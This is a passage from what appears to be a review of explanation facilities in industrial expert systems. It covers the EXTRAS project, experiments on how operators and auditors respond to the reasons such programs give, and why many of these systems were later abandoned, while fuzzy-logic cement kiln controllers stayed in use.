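Model-based explanation has a further risk when rules produce the advice and a separate model explains it. The explanation may be physically sound but not be the basis for the advice. On the summer day described above, Rule 7 would recommend cleaning the cooler, and the causal model could explain how fouling lowers yield, which would make the operator more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Huuskonen preferred to draw explanations from the same knowledge the program used, and doubted that explanations from a separate source were suitable for safety systems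 in power stations.

### The EXTRAS scheme

EXTRAS brought together industrial companies and research groups from across Europe, including Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. It was meant to be a toolkit for building training and decision-support systems. Khan, Kwaan and colleagues, in *Explanation, training and decision support for process control*, sort the questions operators ask into five classes:

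| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| System states | What will happen if I do this? |
| Operator actions | What should I do now? |
| Models | What are the rules of thumb for this equipment? |
| Reasoning | Why does the plant react like this? |
| Documentation | Where is this item located? |

MYCIN's WHY and HOW cover only a small part of this table. To find an answer, the program would first infer the user's task, such as interpreting the current state, predicting a future one or carrying out a plan. It would then search for knowledge at a suitable level of generality, scope and precision.

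Generality had three levels, and the feedwater pump or the fouled cooler could appear at any of them. For the cooler, they might contain the following:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Equations or principles | Heat flow depends on the cleanness and area of the tubes and on the temperature difference |
| Associations | If the outlet is hot and the water is normal, the cooler is probably fouled |
| Procedures | Switch to the spare cooler, drain the dirty one, and clean it |

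Scope is how much of the plant the knowledge covers, from a single component to a subsystem to the whole plant. An operator who asks how to clean the cooler needs a procedure for one component, while an engineer who asks why the yield is falling needs principles that cover the reactor too. The scheme addresses a difficulty Clancey had raised, that a causal explanation has no natural stopping place. With levels, a designer can at least decide where to begin and let the user ask for more.

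The program then put the selected facts into a template. MYCIN had used templates to translate rules, whereas those in EXTRAS were meant to suit different kinds of task.

### The training simulator

Khan and colleagues describe a much narrower application. It trained control-room operators for a combined-cycle power station, which generates electricity with gas and steam turbines. Trainees worked on a full simulator, a near-exact copy of the control room, that Alenia Marconi Systems had supplied to the British company National Power.

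The instructor set a task that combined several procedures with a selection of alarms. The plant had at least 900 procedures, some with up to 200 steps. A monitoring program compared each of the trainee's actions with the procedure and classified any mistake. The explanation program then either showed a message at once or saved it for a review after the exercise. It could report every deviation or only the more serious ones, depending on the trainee's experience.

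One procedure requires the trainee to check that the condenser's water chambers are empty of people, tools and lights, then close the access doors, and then check the valves. If a trainee closed the doors too early, a template might produce this message, whose wording is invented:

```
You closed the waterbox doors before checking that
the waterboxes were empty.
The procedure requires this check at step 2.
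Show: [the procedure]  [a demonstration]  [the goal]
```

The message identifies the mistake and the correct order, but not the reason for that order, which is that somebody might still be inside when the water comes in. Almost anyone can work that out, but the reason for a valve's position would be much harder to guess.

Alarms worked in the same way. The system linked each one to a set of instructions, such as checking the air pressure after a fault in the supply to the generator's circuit breaker. As in OPAS, operators could record their own solutions for less experienced colleagues. The application used no equations, so the top level of the scheme, which would have held most of the justifications, was empty. Khan and colleagues expected to need equations later, in other models that would support higher-level explanations and "what if" questions.

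### Why the richer explanations went into training

Three projects are too few to establish a trend, and AEGIS was intended for live control rooms. But Chevron had also presented OPAS mainly as a teaching tool, and Huuskonen's survey of plant support systems found that few of them explained anything. The cost of models is an obvious reason. In *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*, Cochran, Miller and Bullemer compare AEGIS with a computer assistant for military pilots. They guess that buyers would accept an initial cost of perhaps $10 million for the aircraft system, but only $10,000 to $1 million for a plant system. An air force can also use one model for hundreds of identical aircraft, whereas no two petrochemical plants are alike.

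The AEGIS programme had $16.6 million and the backing of seven oil companies, but its developers still chose procedures, so cost does not fully explain the choice. They argued that a model of normal operation becomes inaccurate when something breaks, which is exactly when an operator needs help. A larger budget would have paid for more fault models, but it would not have produced a list of every possible fault.

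The price of simulation explains EXTRAS even less well, because National Power already had a detailed simulator, yet the EXTRAS developers still had no equations that the explanation program could use. A simulator calculates that the reactor will reach 204 °C, but it does not record which of its thousands of variables an operator would regard as the cause. Before a simulator can be used for explanations, people who understand both the plant and its operators have to select and name the important links, as in the cooler example, and then keep them up to date. That labour is the relevant cost, and buying a simulator does not remove it.

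Training also makes explanation easier. The instructor has chosen the task, so the program starts with the right procedure and doesn't have to diagnose anything. Khan and colleagues write that there was almost never an alternative to the recommended action. The trainee can stop to read, or go through the saved messages after the exercise, and a confusing message wastes a few minutes. In a control room, the program must first diagnose the problem despite faulty sensors and little time, and the operator may act on the answer before anyone can check it.

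## Experiments on how users respond to explanations

Most of the evidence so far about how people received explanations comes from those who built or sold the programs. One example is the report that EPAK's what-if predictions were popular with operators. Researchers also ran experiments, mainly with auditors, users of financial software and students. They found fairly consistently that people accept advice more readily when it comes with reasons, especially justifications. It is much less clear whether reasons help people reject bad advice. In plant simulators, support systems helped operators deal with some faults, but the researchers did not test the reasons separately from the advice.

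### Four outcomes

An explanation facility can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, sorted its possible effects into how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the program and how well they make decisions. For a control room, it is more useful to ask whether operators open the explanations, whether they follow more of the advice, whether they reject wrong advice and whether the plant runs better.

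Researchers have often measured one of these outcomes and drawn conclusions about another. An invented example shows why this is risky. Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of advice in a year, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Rejecting good advice costs the plant $1,000 each time, and following bad advice costs $10,000. The plant then adds an explanation facility, and the operators open it often:

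| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 90 | 68 | 85 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| All advice followed, out of 100 | 72 | 93 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 87 |
| Loss from wrong decisions | $62,000 | $85,000 |

When the program gives reasons, the operators follow more advice and make more correct decisions, and they would probably rate the program more highly in a questionnaire. But the plant loses $23,000 more, because they follow eight pieces of bad advice instead of four. If following bad advice cost less than $4,250 each time, the reasons would save money. An experimenter who counted only how much advice people followed could not tell whether the reasons saved or lost money.

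### Technicians who followed the program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians troubleshooting electromechanical equipment with an expert system. The program directed the diagnosis. The technician's main role was to supply the observations it requested, after which the program chose the next test.

This arrangement works while a case follows the path the program's designers prepared. Cases in the study often left that path, which could happen because an instruction was ambiguous, a technician entered something wrong, or the equipment was in a condition the designers had not foreseen. Technicians who passively carried out the program's requests were in a poor position to notice. Technicians coped better when they took an active part and used their knowledge of the equipment to judge whether the requests still made sense.

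Suppose, for example, that the program prompts a technician for the voltage at terminal 4, but the technician measures terminal 5 by mistake and enters zero. The program infers that the power supply is dead and prompts for six tests on it, each sensible if the supply is dead. A technician who just runs the tests will spend half an hour on the wrong component, but one who is thinking about the equipment may notice that the indicator lamp is lit, which it could not be without power.

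A rule trace would help because it would show that all the reasoning depends on one reading. But the technician has to be suspicious enough to ask for the trace and has to know what the lamp means. The study examined how people worked with a program as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence that explanations help. It is stronger evidence for Stanley's worry about operators who routinely approve a program's recommendations, since they are in much the same position as the passive technicians.

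### Which reasons persuade people

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. For the flooded distillation column, the trace would be the list of rules, the justification would be the paragraph about vapour holding liquid up on the trays, and the explanation of strategy would be the reason for checking the instrument before diagnosing the process. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system, and Ye and Johnson examined how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes the most.

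This agrees with Swartout's taped sessions, in which users kept asking for reasons. It also suggests that the designers of many process systems chose the less persuasive kind of explanation. PICON's tree was a trace without justifications, and G2's logic diagrams also gave no justification for their connections.

However, Ye and Johnson measured persuasion. A justification persuades by connecting the advice to something the reader already believes, and it can do this for wrong advice too, as in the feed cooler example. A change in attitude is therefore an improvement only if the program is right.

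Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and cannot readily be checked. Plant operation only partly fits. Operators hardly need reasons for a diagnosis that somebody can go and check, such as a failed pump. Advice to cut the feed before anyone has found the cause of an upset is much more like the problems auditors face, because the operator may never find out what would have happened without the cut.

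A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justifications were central to users' opinions of a program. Justifications even raised ratings of qualities they should not have affected, such as ease of use. The users seem to have formed a general impression that influenced all their answers. This makes questionnaires about explanation hard to interpret. If operators tell a supplier that a program with good justifications is accurate, reliable and easy to use, all three judgements may reflect the same general impression.

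The largest of these experiments came closer to real work. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues (2006) tested 146 insolvency professionals, 64 senior and 82 junior, with a working system instead of a simulated one. Those who had an explanation facility followed the system's recommendations more closely. The explanations therefore affected what people decided, which goes further than changing what they believed. Whether their decisions improved again depends on the quality of the recommendations.

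It is fairly safe to conclude from these studies that giving reasons increases acceptance. The three studies used different programs, and the participants in two of them were professionals. The results support the MYCIN group's assumption about acceptance. The experiments did not test Swartout's further hope that explanations would help users notice when a case was outside a program's competence.

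### When people ask for reasons

People with a job to finish tend not to stop and learn about their tools, even when doing so would help them finish sooner. Researchers had observed this with online help and called it the production paradox. It implies that users will read explanations mainly when they cannot continue without them.

Gregor (2001), in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a working program for personal financial planning. They used more explanations on cooperative problems, where both the user and the program had to contribute to the solution. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully in a guided session beforehand.

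This suggests that the way a plant divides work between operators and the program affects how often operators ask for reasons. An operator at the Norske Skog mill can approve a change to the paper without understanding it, but needs to know what the program is meant to achieve when choosing between two corrections or supplying a figure the program lacks. The heavy use of PITCH EXPERT's explanations fits this pattern, since engineers could answer its questions better if they knew what each was for. The influence of the guided session is also encouraging for plants, which already train their operators and could easily include an hour with the explanations.

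Gregor also found that people who used more explanations solved the problems better, with some evidence that this relationship was stronger when the problems required cooperation. This is the most direct evidence from these studies that explanations may help people do better work. But the participants decided how many explanations to read. Careful people may read more explanations and also make fewer mistakes, in which case the explanations need not have improved anything. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to choose at random who gets explanations and compare how well the two groups do.

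In the dissertation on explanation, some users saw explanations automatically and others had to request them. The results indicated that even one extra keystroke may affect whether a user looks at an explanation. *Situation awareness in process control; designing the human interface* similarly reports that operators in ship control experiments understood the situation better when they could reach diagnostic information more easily.

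If auditors will not press a key to see a reason, operators facing many alarms probably won't either. This counts against PICON, COOKER and OPAS, which made operators ask for the reasons. However, an automatic explanation takes up screen space whether or not the operator needs it. If the message has room for one line of explanation, the experiments suggest that it should be a justification.

Users' experience affects which explanations they ask for. In the insolvency experiment, juniors used the explanations available before the recommendation, such as what a question means and why the answer matters, more than seniors did. Seniors mostly used the explanations available afterwards, which covered how the system had reached its result. By that measure, PITCH EXPERT's first-time users behaved like novices, because they constantly asked "why". A plant with new and experienced operators on the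 same shift would need both kinds of explanation.

### Support systems in simulated plants

Few experiments had people control a process, and those described here did not test explanation separately from advice. They show whether a support system helps, but not whether its explanations contributed anything.

*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) reports an experiment with a simulated nuclear power station. One group of operators had a knowledge-based system that detected faults and inferred their causes and consequences. A control group did the same task with the displays of a normally equipped control room. Beforehand, the system could plausibly have been expected to help operators by supplying information, or to hinder them by leaving them nothing to do except follow it or by giving them one more thing to understand and check.

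The aided operators performed better when several failures had occurred together and when they had not practised the fault during training. Operators most need help in these cases, which FALCON had been unable to handle.

A recent series of experiments used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, and analysed results from 87 of them. They divided the participants into four groups and gave each group one more form of support than the last:

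| Group | Support |
|---|---|
| 1 | Paper procedures and unfiltered alarms |
| 2 | Paper procedures, with the less important alarms filtered out |
| 3 | Filtered alarms and procedures on the screen |
| 4 | The same as group 3, and an AI support system |

The AI system detected a fault early and told the participant what might happen and how to recover. Its instructions were much shorter than the standard procedure and changed with the state of the plant.

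Each participant dealt with three faults. Two affected the methanol tank, where nitrogen maintains the pressure to keep air from entering and forming a flammable mixture. In one, the automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the other, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third fault was in the cooling system downstream of the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Only a colleague in the field could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the eighteenth minute.

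The comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the AI system. "Yes" in this table means that group 4 did better by a margin that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty:

| Result with the AI system | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster first action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fewer alarms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Less serious consequences | No | Yes | No |
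| Fewer errors | No | No | No |

Roughly, participants made an error if they failed to bring the tank's pressure back under control or let the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm. For the two simpler faults, the AI system clearly made participants faster, but it improved the outcome for the plant in only one of them. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" for both, but they graded this by how quickly participants recovered the pressure, so it repeats the finding about speed.

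In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms, which is not obviously an advantage. Amazu and colleagues ran more than thirty tests comparing these two groups, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. They conclude, sensibly, that the system's usefulness may be limited in very demanding situations. But the experiment was too small to show that the system had no benefit. Even if the AI system had halved the share of participants who made an error, from 60 to 30 percent, an experiment with 21 people in each group would have missed the effect at least about half the time.

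Filtering the alarms seems to have helped more during the alarm flood. Group 2 made fewer errors than group 1, although the evidence was not very strong (p = 0.034). If the result is confirmed, it suggests that operators in this situation benefit more from fewer messages than from better ones, and that designers should reduce the alarms before adding explanations to them.

These results differ from those of the nuclear experiment, in which the aid helped most with unfamiliar and multiple faults, but they don't necessarily contradict them, because the tasks were different. Sassen and colleagues report how well operators diagnosed the faults. In the formaldehyde plant, diagnosing the cooling fault correctly did not give the participant a way to repair it, and the hard part was to keep adjusting the process for a quarter of an hour while alarms sounded. A support system can help operators diagnose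 a fault without helping them much with controlling the process afterwards.

#### Less work, less awareness

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator to compare 47 people with and without the AI panel. The panel gave the root cause of a predicted failure, a short procedure and sometimes an exact setting from a learned controller. The two papers come from the same project and probably share participants, so they are not independent.

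People with the panel acted sooner, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. They left the plant in nearly the same condition as the other group did. They scored lower on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Abbas and colleagues claim the opposite in their abstract, but they state in the results section that awareness fell along with workload. They give no significance tests for these differences, so the fall in awareness may be due to chance.

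If the effect is real, it resembles what Roth and colleagues had found among technicians. Eye-tracking showed that people with the AI panel looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. Following four short instructions takes less work than going through a full procedure, but it also gives people less opportunity to think about the plant. Stating the root cause on the panel evidently didn't prevent this.

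Participants differed in how they used the panel's procedure. One followed only that procedure, another ignored it in favour of the standard procedures, and another checked each against the other. Participants who found the AI's suggestions easier to understand also tended to have better situational awareness, but this is weak evidence in favour of explanation. The paper examined dozens of correlations and shows those above 0.4. With about 25 people in the AI group, a correlation of that size arises by chance about one time in twenty. The link may also exist because people who understood the plant better found the suggestions easier to follow.

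The same paper summarises a nuclear experiment with more favourable results. Thirty-two graduate students used a support system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. They made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time to decide. The benefit may have been clearer because picking a procedure from a list is a narrower task than controlling a plant.

#### How to test the reasons

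Measuring the effect of explanations requires at least two groups that get the same advice, only one of which also gets the reasons. In the formaldehyde plant, one panel would show only the recovery steps and another would add the cause and the likely consequences. Researchers outside process control have used such designs. *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems* describes an experiment with four conditions, which varied two things independently: whether users received explanations of the principles behind a program's recommendations, and whether they saw its rules as a graphical hierarchy or saw the same information in a flat layout. This design separates the effect of justification from the effect of clearer presentation. G2's suppliers did not establish which of the two accounted for any benefit from its diagrams.

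### Recognising wrong advice

The experiments provide the least evidence about correct rejection, where a user rejects a bad suggestion. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned controller's suggestions as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error. That is reasonable if the suggestions were as good as the researchers believed, but this scoring cannot distinguish a participant who rejects a bad suggestion for a good reason from one who is careless.

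*Perspectives on Human Error*, a review of how people make mistakes in complex work, discusses how much evidence an operator needs to justify ignoring a program's diagnosis when it differs from their own. Operators who demand too much evidence that the program is wrong will follow it into its mistakes, but if they demand too little, they will lose the benefit of having it.

The review also describes fixation, in which people form a sensible first impression and then fail to revise it as new evidence arrives. This is more likely when the early signs point strongly to a wrong answer and the later signs of the right one are weaker. The column with a high pressure difference and a falling base level might be such a case. These signs point to flooding, so the operator cuts the steam. Later, a slow rise in another pressure suggests that a line is blocked.

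A program could help break a fixation or reinforce it. It reads the same early measurements as the operator, so if it reaches the same wrong conclusion, its trace will list evidence the operator already finds convincing. According to the review, breaking a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh view of the situation. A program can provide something like this if it keeps testing its conclusion against new data and alerts the operator when the conclusion changes. The formaldehyde panel did part of this by flashing its acknowledgement box whenever a suggestion changed. An explanation that also listed the evidence against the current diagnosis, as PITCH EXPERT's records did, would give the operator reason to doubt the diagnosis.

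*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a recent study with hospital staff, aimed partly to ensure that people would not make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct warning only because its explanation was flawed. The warnings come from a machine-learning program that alerts staff up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The program does not give reasons, so separate software works them out afterwards. The researchers showed clinicians accurate predictions with explanations that varied in correctness.

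Huuskonen had worried about this situation, in which the explanation and the advice come from different sources. If the two can be wrong independently, a poor explanation is no longer a reliable sign of poor advice, and a reader who treats it as one will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. The study collected clinicians' views but did not measure their decisions. All the predictions were accurate, so it also could not show whether anyone would have noticed a false one.

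The newer studies therefore do not contradict the older findings. Like the nuclear experiment, the formaldehyde experiments showed that a diagnostic aid can help, but they also gave reason for caution about alarm floods. None of these experiments compared kinds of explanation, so they do not test Ye and Johnson's result about justifications. Swartout's hope that users would notice a program's limits remains largely untested in the control room.

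### Auditors and students in place of operators

Process operators often lack the time that auditors have to reread an explanation while the accounts stay unchanged. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* describes a chemical plant simulator in which the operator has two minutes to deal with a disturbance before the plant shuts itself down. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read takes up a sixth of that time. The finding that justifications persuade people better than traces probably applies to operators too, because it concerns what a reason contains. Findings about how often people ask for reasons are less applicable, since they depend on people having time to ask.

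Students resemble new operators more than experienced ones because they know the chemistry but not the plant. A short procedure with the right values tells them much that a veteran would already know. As with RESCU, the best operators have the least to gain. The improvements in the formaldehyde plant are therefore probably larger than an experienced crew would see, though they may be a fair guide to how a newcomer would do on a night shift. The insolvency experiment is another reason for caution, because juniors and seniors wanted different explanations from the same system.

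Some researchers have tried harder to find suitable participants. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica of an electricity control room, with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers looked for people with substantial experience of real-time grid operation, but COVID restrictions meant testing them one at a time. Operators normally work in a crew, and a colleague who sees the problem afresh may be the best protection against a program's mistakes.

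Students differ from operators most when the advice is wrong. In the distillation example, the trace helped the operator reject the advice only because the operator already knew about the recalibrated level gauge. A student in a simulator would have no reason to doubt the same trace unless the experimenter had arranged for a technician to mention the gauge.

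## How long the systems lasted and why they were dropped

Plants abandoned many of the early expert systems for process control within a few years, but rule-based controllers for cement kilns stayed on the market for decades. Their record is therefore mixed, although many people remember expert systems as a disappointment of the 1980s and the best-known follow-up study supports that view. Better explanations would probably have saved only a few of the abandoned programs, because most of the reasons for dropping them had little to do with what operators understood.

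### Surveys of survival

For *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) telephoned to find out what had happened to an important subset of the commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. Losing two-thirds in five years is equivalent to losing about 20 percent of the remaining systems each year. At that rate, half are gone in a little over three years.

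The systems were dropped mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Most were not dropped for poor technical or economic performance.

Gill's totals cover commercial systems of all kinds and do not show how process control compared with other fields such as lending or sales. They also include no comparison with ordinary software, which companies replace too. The catalogue may have contained unusually many showpieces, which a company can drop once they have served their purpose.

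The British evidence is more about how few systems companies had than how long they kept them. In the later 1980s, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, updated a 1984 report for the Alvey Directorate. They approached ten companies that used the technology and five that supplied services, and visited all but one. They picked organisations likely to have interesting experience, left out the banks, and did not intend the sample to be representative. Even in this favourable sample, the most experienced teams had only 8 to 12 applications in operation. Slightly more teams had between two and five, and some well-known organisations had yet to deliver one. Most of the applications were simple. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of UK organisations, also found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles. Both surveys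 covered business in general.

Szladow's 1995 Canadian study is more specific to process control, which accounted for about 40 percent of the 177 systems in its catalogue. Another 20 percent were for monitoring. Szladow also surveyed more than 50 developers and users around the world. Over 60 percent of them rated the success of their applications as high or very high, and fewer than 20 percent rated it as low or very low. But 27 percent had at least one application from which they could see or determine no benefit.

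These ratings are weak evidence of how long the systems lasted, because most of the applications were less than three years old. If they fell out of use at the rate Gill's figures imply, nearly half would be out of use within three years. The respondents were also active in the field, and many were rating their own work.

The nearest thing to a survival figure for process control is Stanley's remark in *Expert Systems in the Process Industries* (1992) that the early custom-coded systems had proved impossible to maintain and were no longer in use. FALCON was one of them. Stanley adds that most attempts to adapt ordinary shells to plants were ineffective. They were generally too slow and too hard to justify economically, and often too unreliable. LISP programs could stop at seemingly random moments while they reclaimed memory. Gensym sold the replacement for such programs, but the complaint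 is believable because the 1988 survey of real-time systems had already found that ordinary shells met few of a plant's demands. Some of the early failures in process control were therefore technical, unlike most of those in Gill's sample.

### Claims of savings at DuPont and Monsanto

DuPont stated that it "routinely" saw returns on investment as high as 10 to 1. Stanley repeats the figure from articles of 1989 and 1990 and applies it to DuPont's online systems. The wording is ambiguous, because "as high as" describes the best results while "routinely" suggests the usual ones. If a company spends the same amount on each of 20 projects, and four return ten times their cost while the rest return nothing, it can truthfully report several returns of 10 to 1, but its overall return is only 2 to 1.

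A high ratio of savings to cost is also easier to reach with a cheap program. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises a study of 130 expert systems at DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. A program that costs $4,000 of an engineer's time has to save only $40,000 to return ten to one. Online systems usually cost more than that, and it is not clear whether DuPont's figure included the small programs.

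Checking the claim would require a list of every project, including the abandoned ones, with the cost of upkeep and the savings recorded in the plant's accounts. DuPont did not publish such details because, according to Stanley, it regarded its online systems as a competitive advantage.

Monsanto estimated that process interruptions at its Krummrich plant cost $500,000 a year and that the expert system saved half of this. Stanley, who worked for the supplier, published the figure, but Monsanto made the estimate. The system went online in September 1989, and the sources Stanley cites for the figure date from November 1989 to October 1990, so Monsanto based its estimate on about a year of operation at most.

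That is a short time for measuring rare events. If a plant averages ten interruptions a year, it will have five or fewer about one year in fifteen by chance. The plant's log of interruptions for several years before and after installation would be better evidence. An engineer could also check the program's own log to see whether the program had detected each fault early enough for somebody to prevent an interruption.

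Some of the other savings that Stanley reports would have been easier to verify. For example, Alcoa used a closed-loop system to cure parts made of graphite fibre and resin, and cut the processing time by an average of 30 percent. Anyone with the production records could have compared the times for similar parts under the old and new methods.

### Expert control of cement kilns

Cement kilns are the strongest evidence against the view that expert systems disappointed. A kiln is a long, slowly rotating tube in which a flame heats ground limestone and other minerals until they form hard lumps called clinker. Szladow explains that kilns are hard to model and often become unstable at lower temperatures, so operators tend to run them hotter than necessary, which wastes fuel. For example, if the clinker needs at least 1,430 °C and the temperature swings by 40 degrees under manual control, the operator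 has to aim for 1,470 °C. With a controller that holds the swings to 15 degrees, the target can drop to 1,445 °C.

Most of these controllers used fuzzy logic. In an invented example, a temperature of 1,436 °C counts as 0.6 "OK" and 0.4 "low". One rule keeps the fuel unchanged when the temperature is OK, and another raises the fuel by 2 percent when the temperature is low. The controller weights the two actions by these values and raises the fuel by 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percent. The rules come from operators, but the controller can make many small corrections that no operator would have the patience to make.

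*Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first fuzzy-logic experiments on a cement kiln to 1978 and the first rule-based expert system for kiln control to 1982. That system was apparently LINKman. Haspel (1992), in *ABB-LINKman Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*, traces LINKman to work at the cement company Blue Circle and counts 42 plants that had installed it. Szladow gives 55 a few years later, and notes that the engineering company ABB bought the technology in 1991, after several plants had proved it. In 2004, more than twenty years after the first version, Process Engineering's *Cementing success* still described LINKman as a popular choice among cement producers.

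The gain of 4 to 5 percent comes from King (1992), in *Expert supervision and control of a large-scale plant*, an account of a Greek cement plant whose expert control system had started work in 1985. Nine fuzzy subsystems supervised the plant, and four of them together controlled the kiln and its cooler. King reports increases in productivity and reductions in energy of about 4 to 5 percent, along with less maintenance, compared with manual control. Szladow lists similar gains elsewhere:

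| User | Production | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| General Cement, Greece | up 4% to 5% | down 4% |
| Cementos Cruz Azul, Mexico | up 1.7% | down 8.2% |
| Ciments Français, France | up 5% | heat down 3%, electricity down 8% |
| Lafarge, average plant | up 5% | down 5% |
| LINKman users | not stated | fuel down 2.5% to 5% |

The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The Greek entry is for the plant King described, and it cites his article. The figures for LINKman came from Haspel, whose company sold it. Szladow could not confirm the benefits in the group of entries that includes Lafarge's. King compared the results with manual control, so a good conventional controller might have produced part of the gain.

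A cement company could check a claimed fuel saving quite easily by switching the controller on and off in alternate weeks. If the fuel used per tonne of clinker typically varies by 4 percent from day to day, 30 days on and 30 days off would measure the difference to within about one percentage point, so a 4 percent saving would be easy to detect. Comparing one year with the next is much less reliable, because the plant may also have changed its fuel or repaired its kiln.

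The companies' later decisions are more persuasive than the percentages. Lafarge put its controller into 25 plants, which it probably would not have done if the early ones had failed. Several suppliers later offered kiln controllers based on mathematical models or machine learning, but according to World Cement's *High level control in cement production*, many companies have returned to fuzzy logic because it is more robust. Expert control for kilns is still sold today, for example as *ECS/ProcessExpert* from Fuller Technologies, formerly FLSmidth Cement. An FLS product called ECS was already in Szladow's catalogue. The product's long life is better evidence than its advertised savings of up to 7 percent, which are a sales claim.

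Kilns suited these systems for several reasons. They resemble one another more than chemical plants do, so a supplier could spread the cost of upkeep over dozens of customers. The rule bases were small. Each of the Greek subsystems had fewer than 125 rules, and 40 or 50 were usually enough, whereas FALCON had about 650. The systems also cut the fuel bill every day, while a program that diagnoses faults may be of no use for months.

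### Why plants dropped them

Upkeep, which had troubled DuPont with FALCON, is the best-documented reason process-control systems were dropped. If engineers make 20 changes to a plant each year, and each change makes three rules wrong, 120 rules will be out of date after two years without maintenance, nearly a fifth of a program the size of FALCON. Correcting them is slow. Nurminen and colleagues found that changing one number in one rule requires a thorough understanding of the possible effects, and that nobody can test every path through a large rule base. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins considered expert systems far easier to maintain than large programs in COBOL, a business programming language, but they had seen mostly small applications, which did not depend on a plant's pipework.

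Better explanations could have helped engineers keep the rules up to date. A trace leads an engineer to the rule behind a wrong message, but not to an outdated rule that fails to fire when it should, because a missing message has no trace. A justification that recorded the rule's assumptions would have been more useful. If a rule about vessel B carried the note "assumes that B has no bypass", an engineer planning a bypass could search for it before the program went wrong. Somebody would still have had to write the notes and correct the rules.

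There is less evidence that nuisance announcements led plants to abandon their systems. DuPont and Monsanto had this problem and reduced it by waiting for repeated detections. Only 9 percent of Szladow's respondents named poor reliability as a barrier to putting a system into use. But nuisance announcements may have done more gradual damage. Szladow warns that operators can easily ignore an advisory system and are likely to stop using it if they find it less knowledgeable than themselves.

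An explanation helps the operator dismiss a false message faster. If it cuts the time from two minutes to 20 seconds, ten false messages a day take about three minutes instead of 20. Filtering out false messages was the better remedy, because explanations still leave the operator with ten interruptions and may only make it clearer how often the program is wrong.

Connecting the program to the plant's other computers was the most common difficulty in Szladow's survey, where 45 percent of respondents named integration into operations as a barrier to implementation and 18 percent named resistance from operating staff. Stanley also writes that integration took a significant part of the effort. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study by Millett and Powell in which users of stand-alone systems disliked having to retype data that another computer already held. Explanations could not have reduced the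 work of integration, and would have added to it if the plant wanted them to appear on the operators' usual consoles.

Many programs also depended on one or two enthusiasts. Gill lists the inability to retain developers among the main causes of disuse, and D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warned that some projects relied too heavily on a single departmental manager. A new expert may also see the subject differently. According to Nurminen and colleagues, a rule base can become inconsistent when one expert helps build it and another maintains it. A written record of why each rule existed would have made a successor's job much easier, but it could not have replaced a manager who had defended the project's budget.

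An explanation facility could not protect a program from a change in the business. Nokia used a program called DXCON to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchange equipment between 1990 and about 1997. The company stopped using it when fixed exchanges became a less important business, a change unrelated to how well DXCON worked or explained its results.

### Absorption into ordinary software

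Some expert systems survived under new names or after being moved to ordinary computers and programming languages. Nurminen and colleagues followed eight programs, including DXCON, that Nokia's research centre had started between 1986 and 1990. None of them controlled a process plant, and all were successes that the researchers had helped to build, so they do not show how often such systems failed. Nokia's engineers moved most of them from specialised computers and languages to ordinary ones. Three continued, at least in part, as products of independent companies, two of them under new names. Only one, a program for assessing farm loans at a Finnish bank, successfully used if-then rules in regular operation. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that such rules were a poor way to represent engineering knowledge.

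Hutton and colleagues report a similar view among process engineers, that once analysis has identified the right rules, the problem is effectively solved. For the flooded distillation column, an engineer would need some time to find out that steam was the cause and that 0.25 bar was a sensible limit. A programmer could then write the whole four-rule diagnosis in a few lines of ordinary control code, and the plant would no longer need an inference engine or anyone who understood one.

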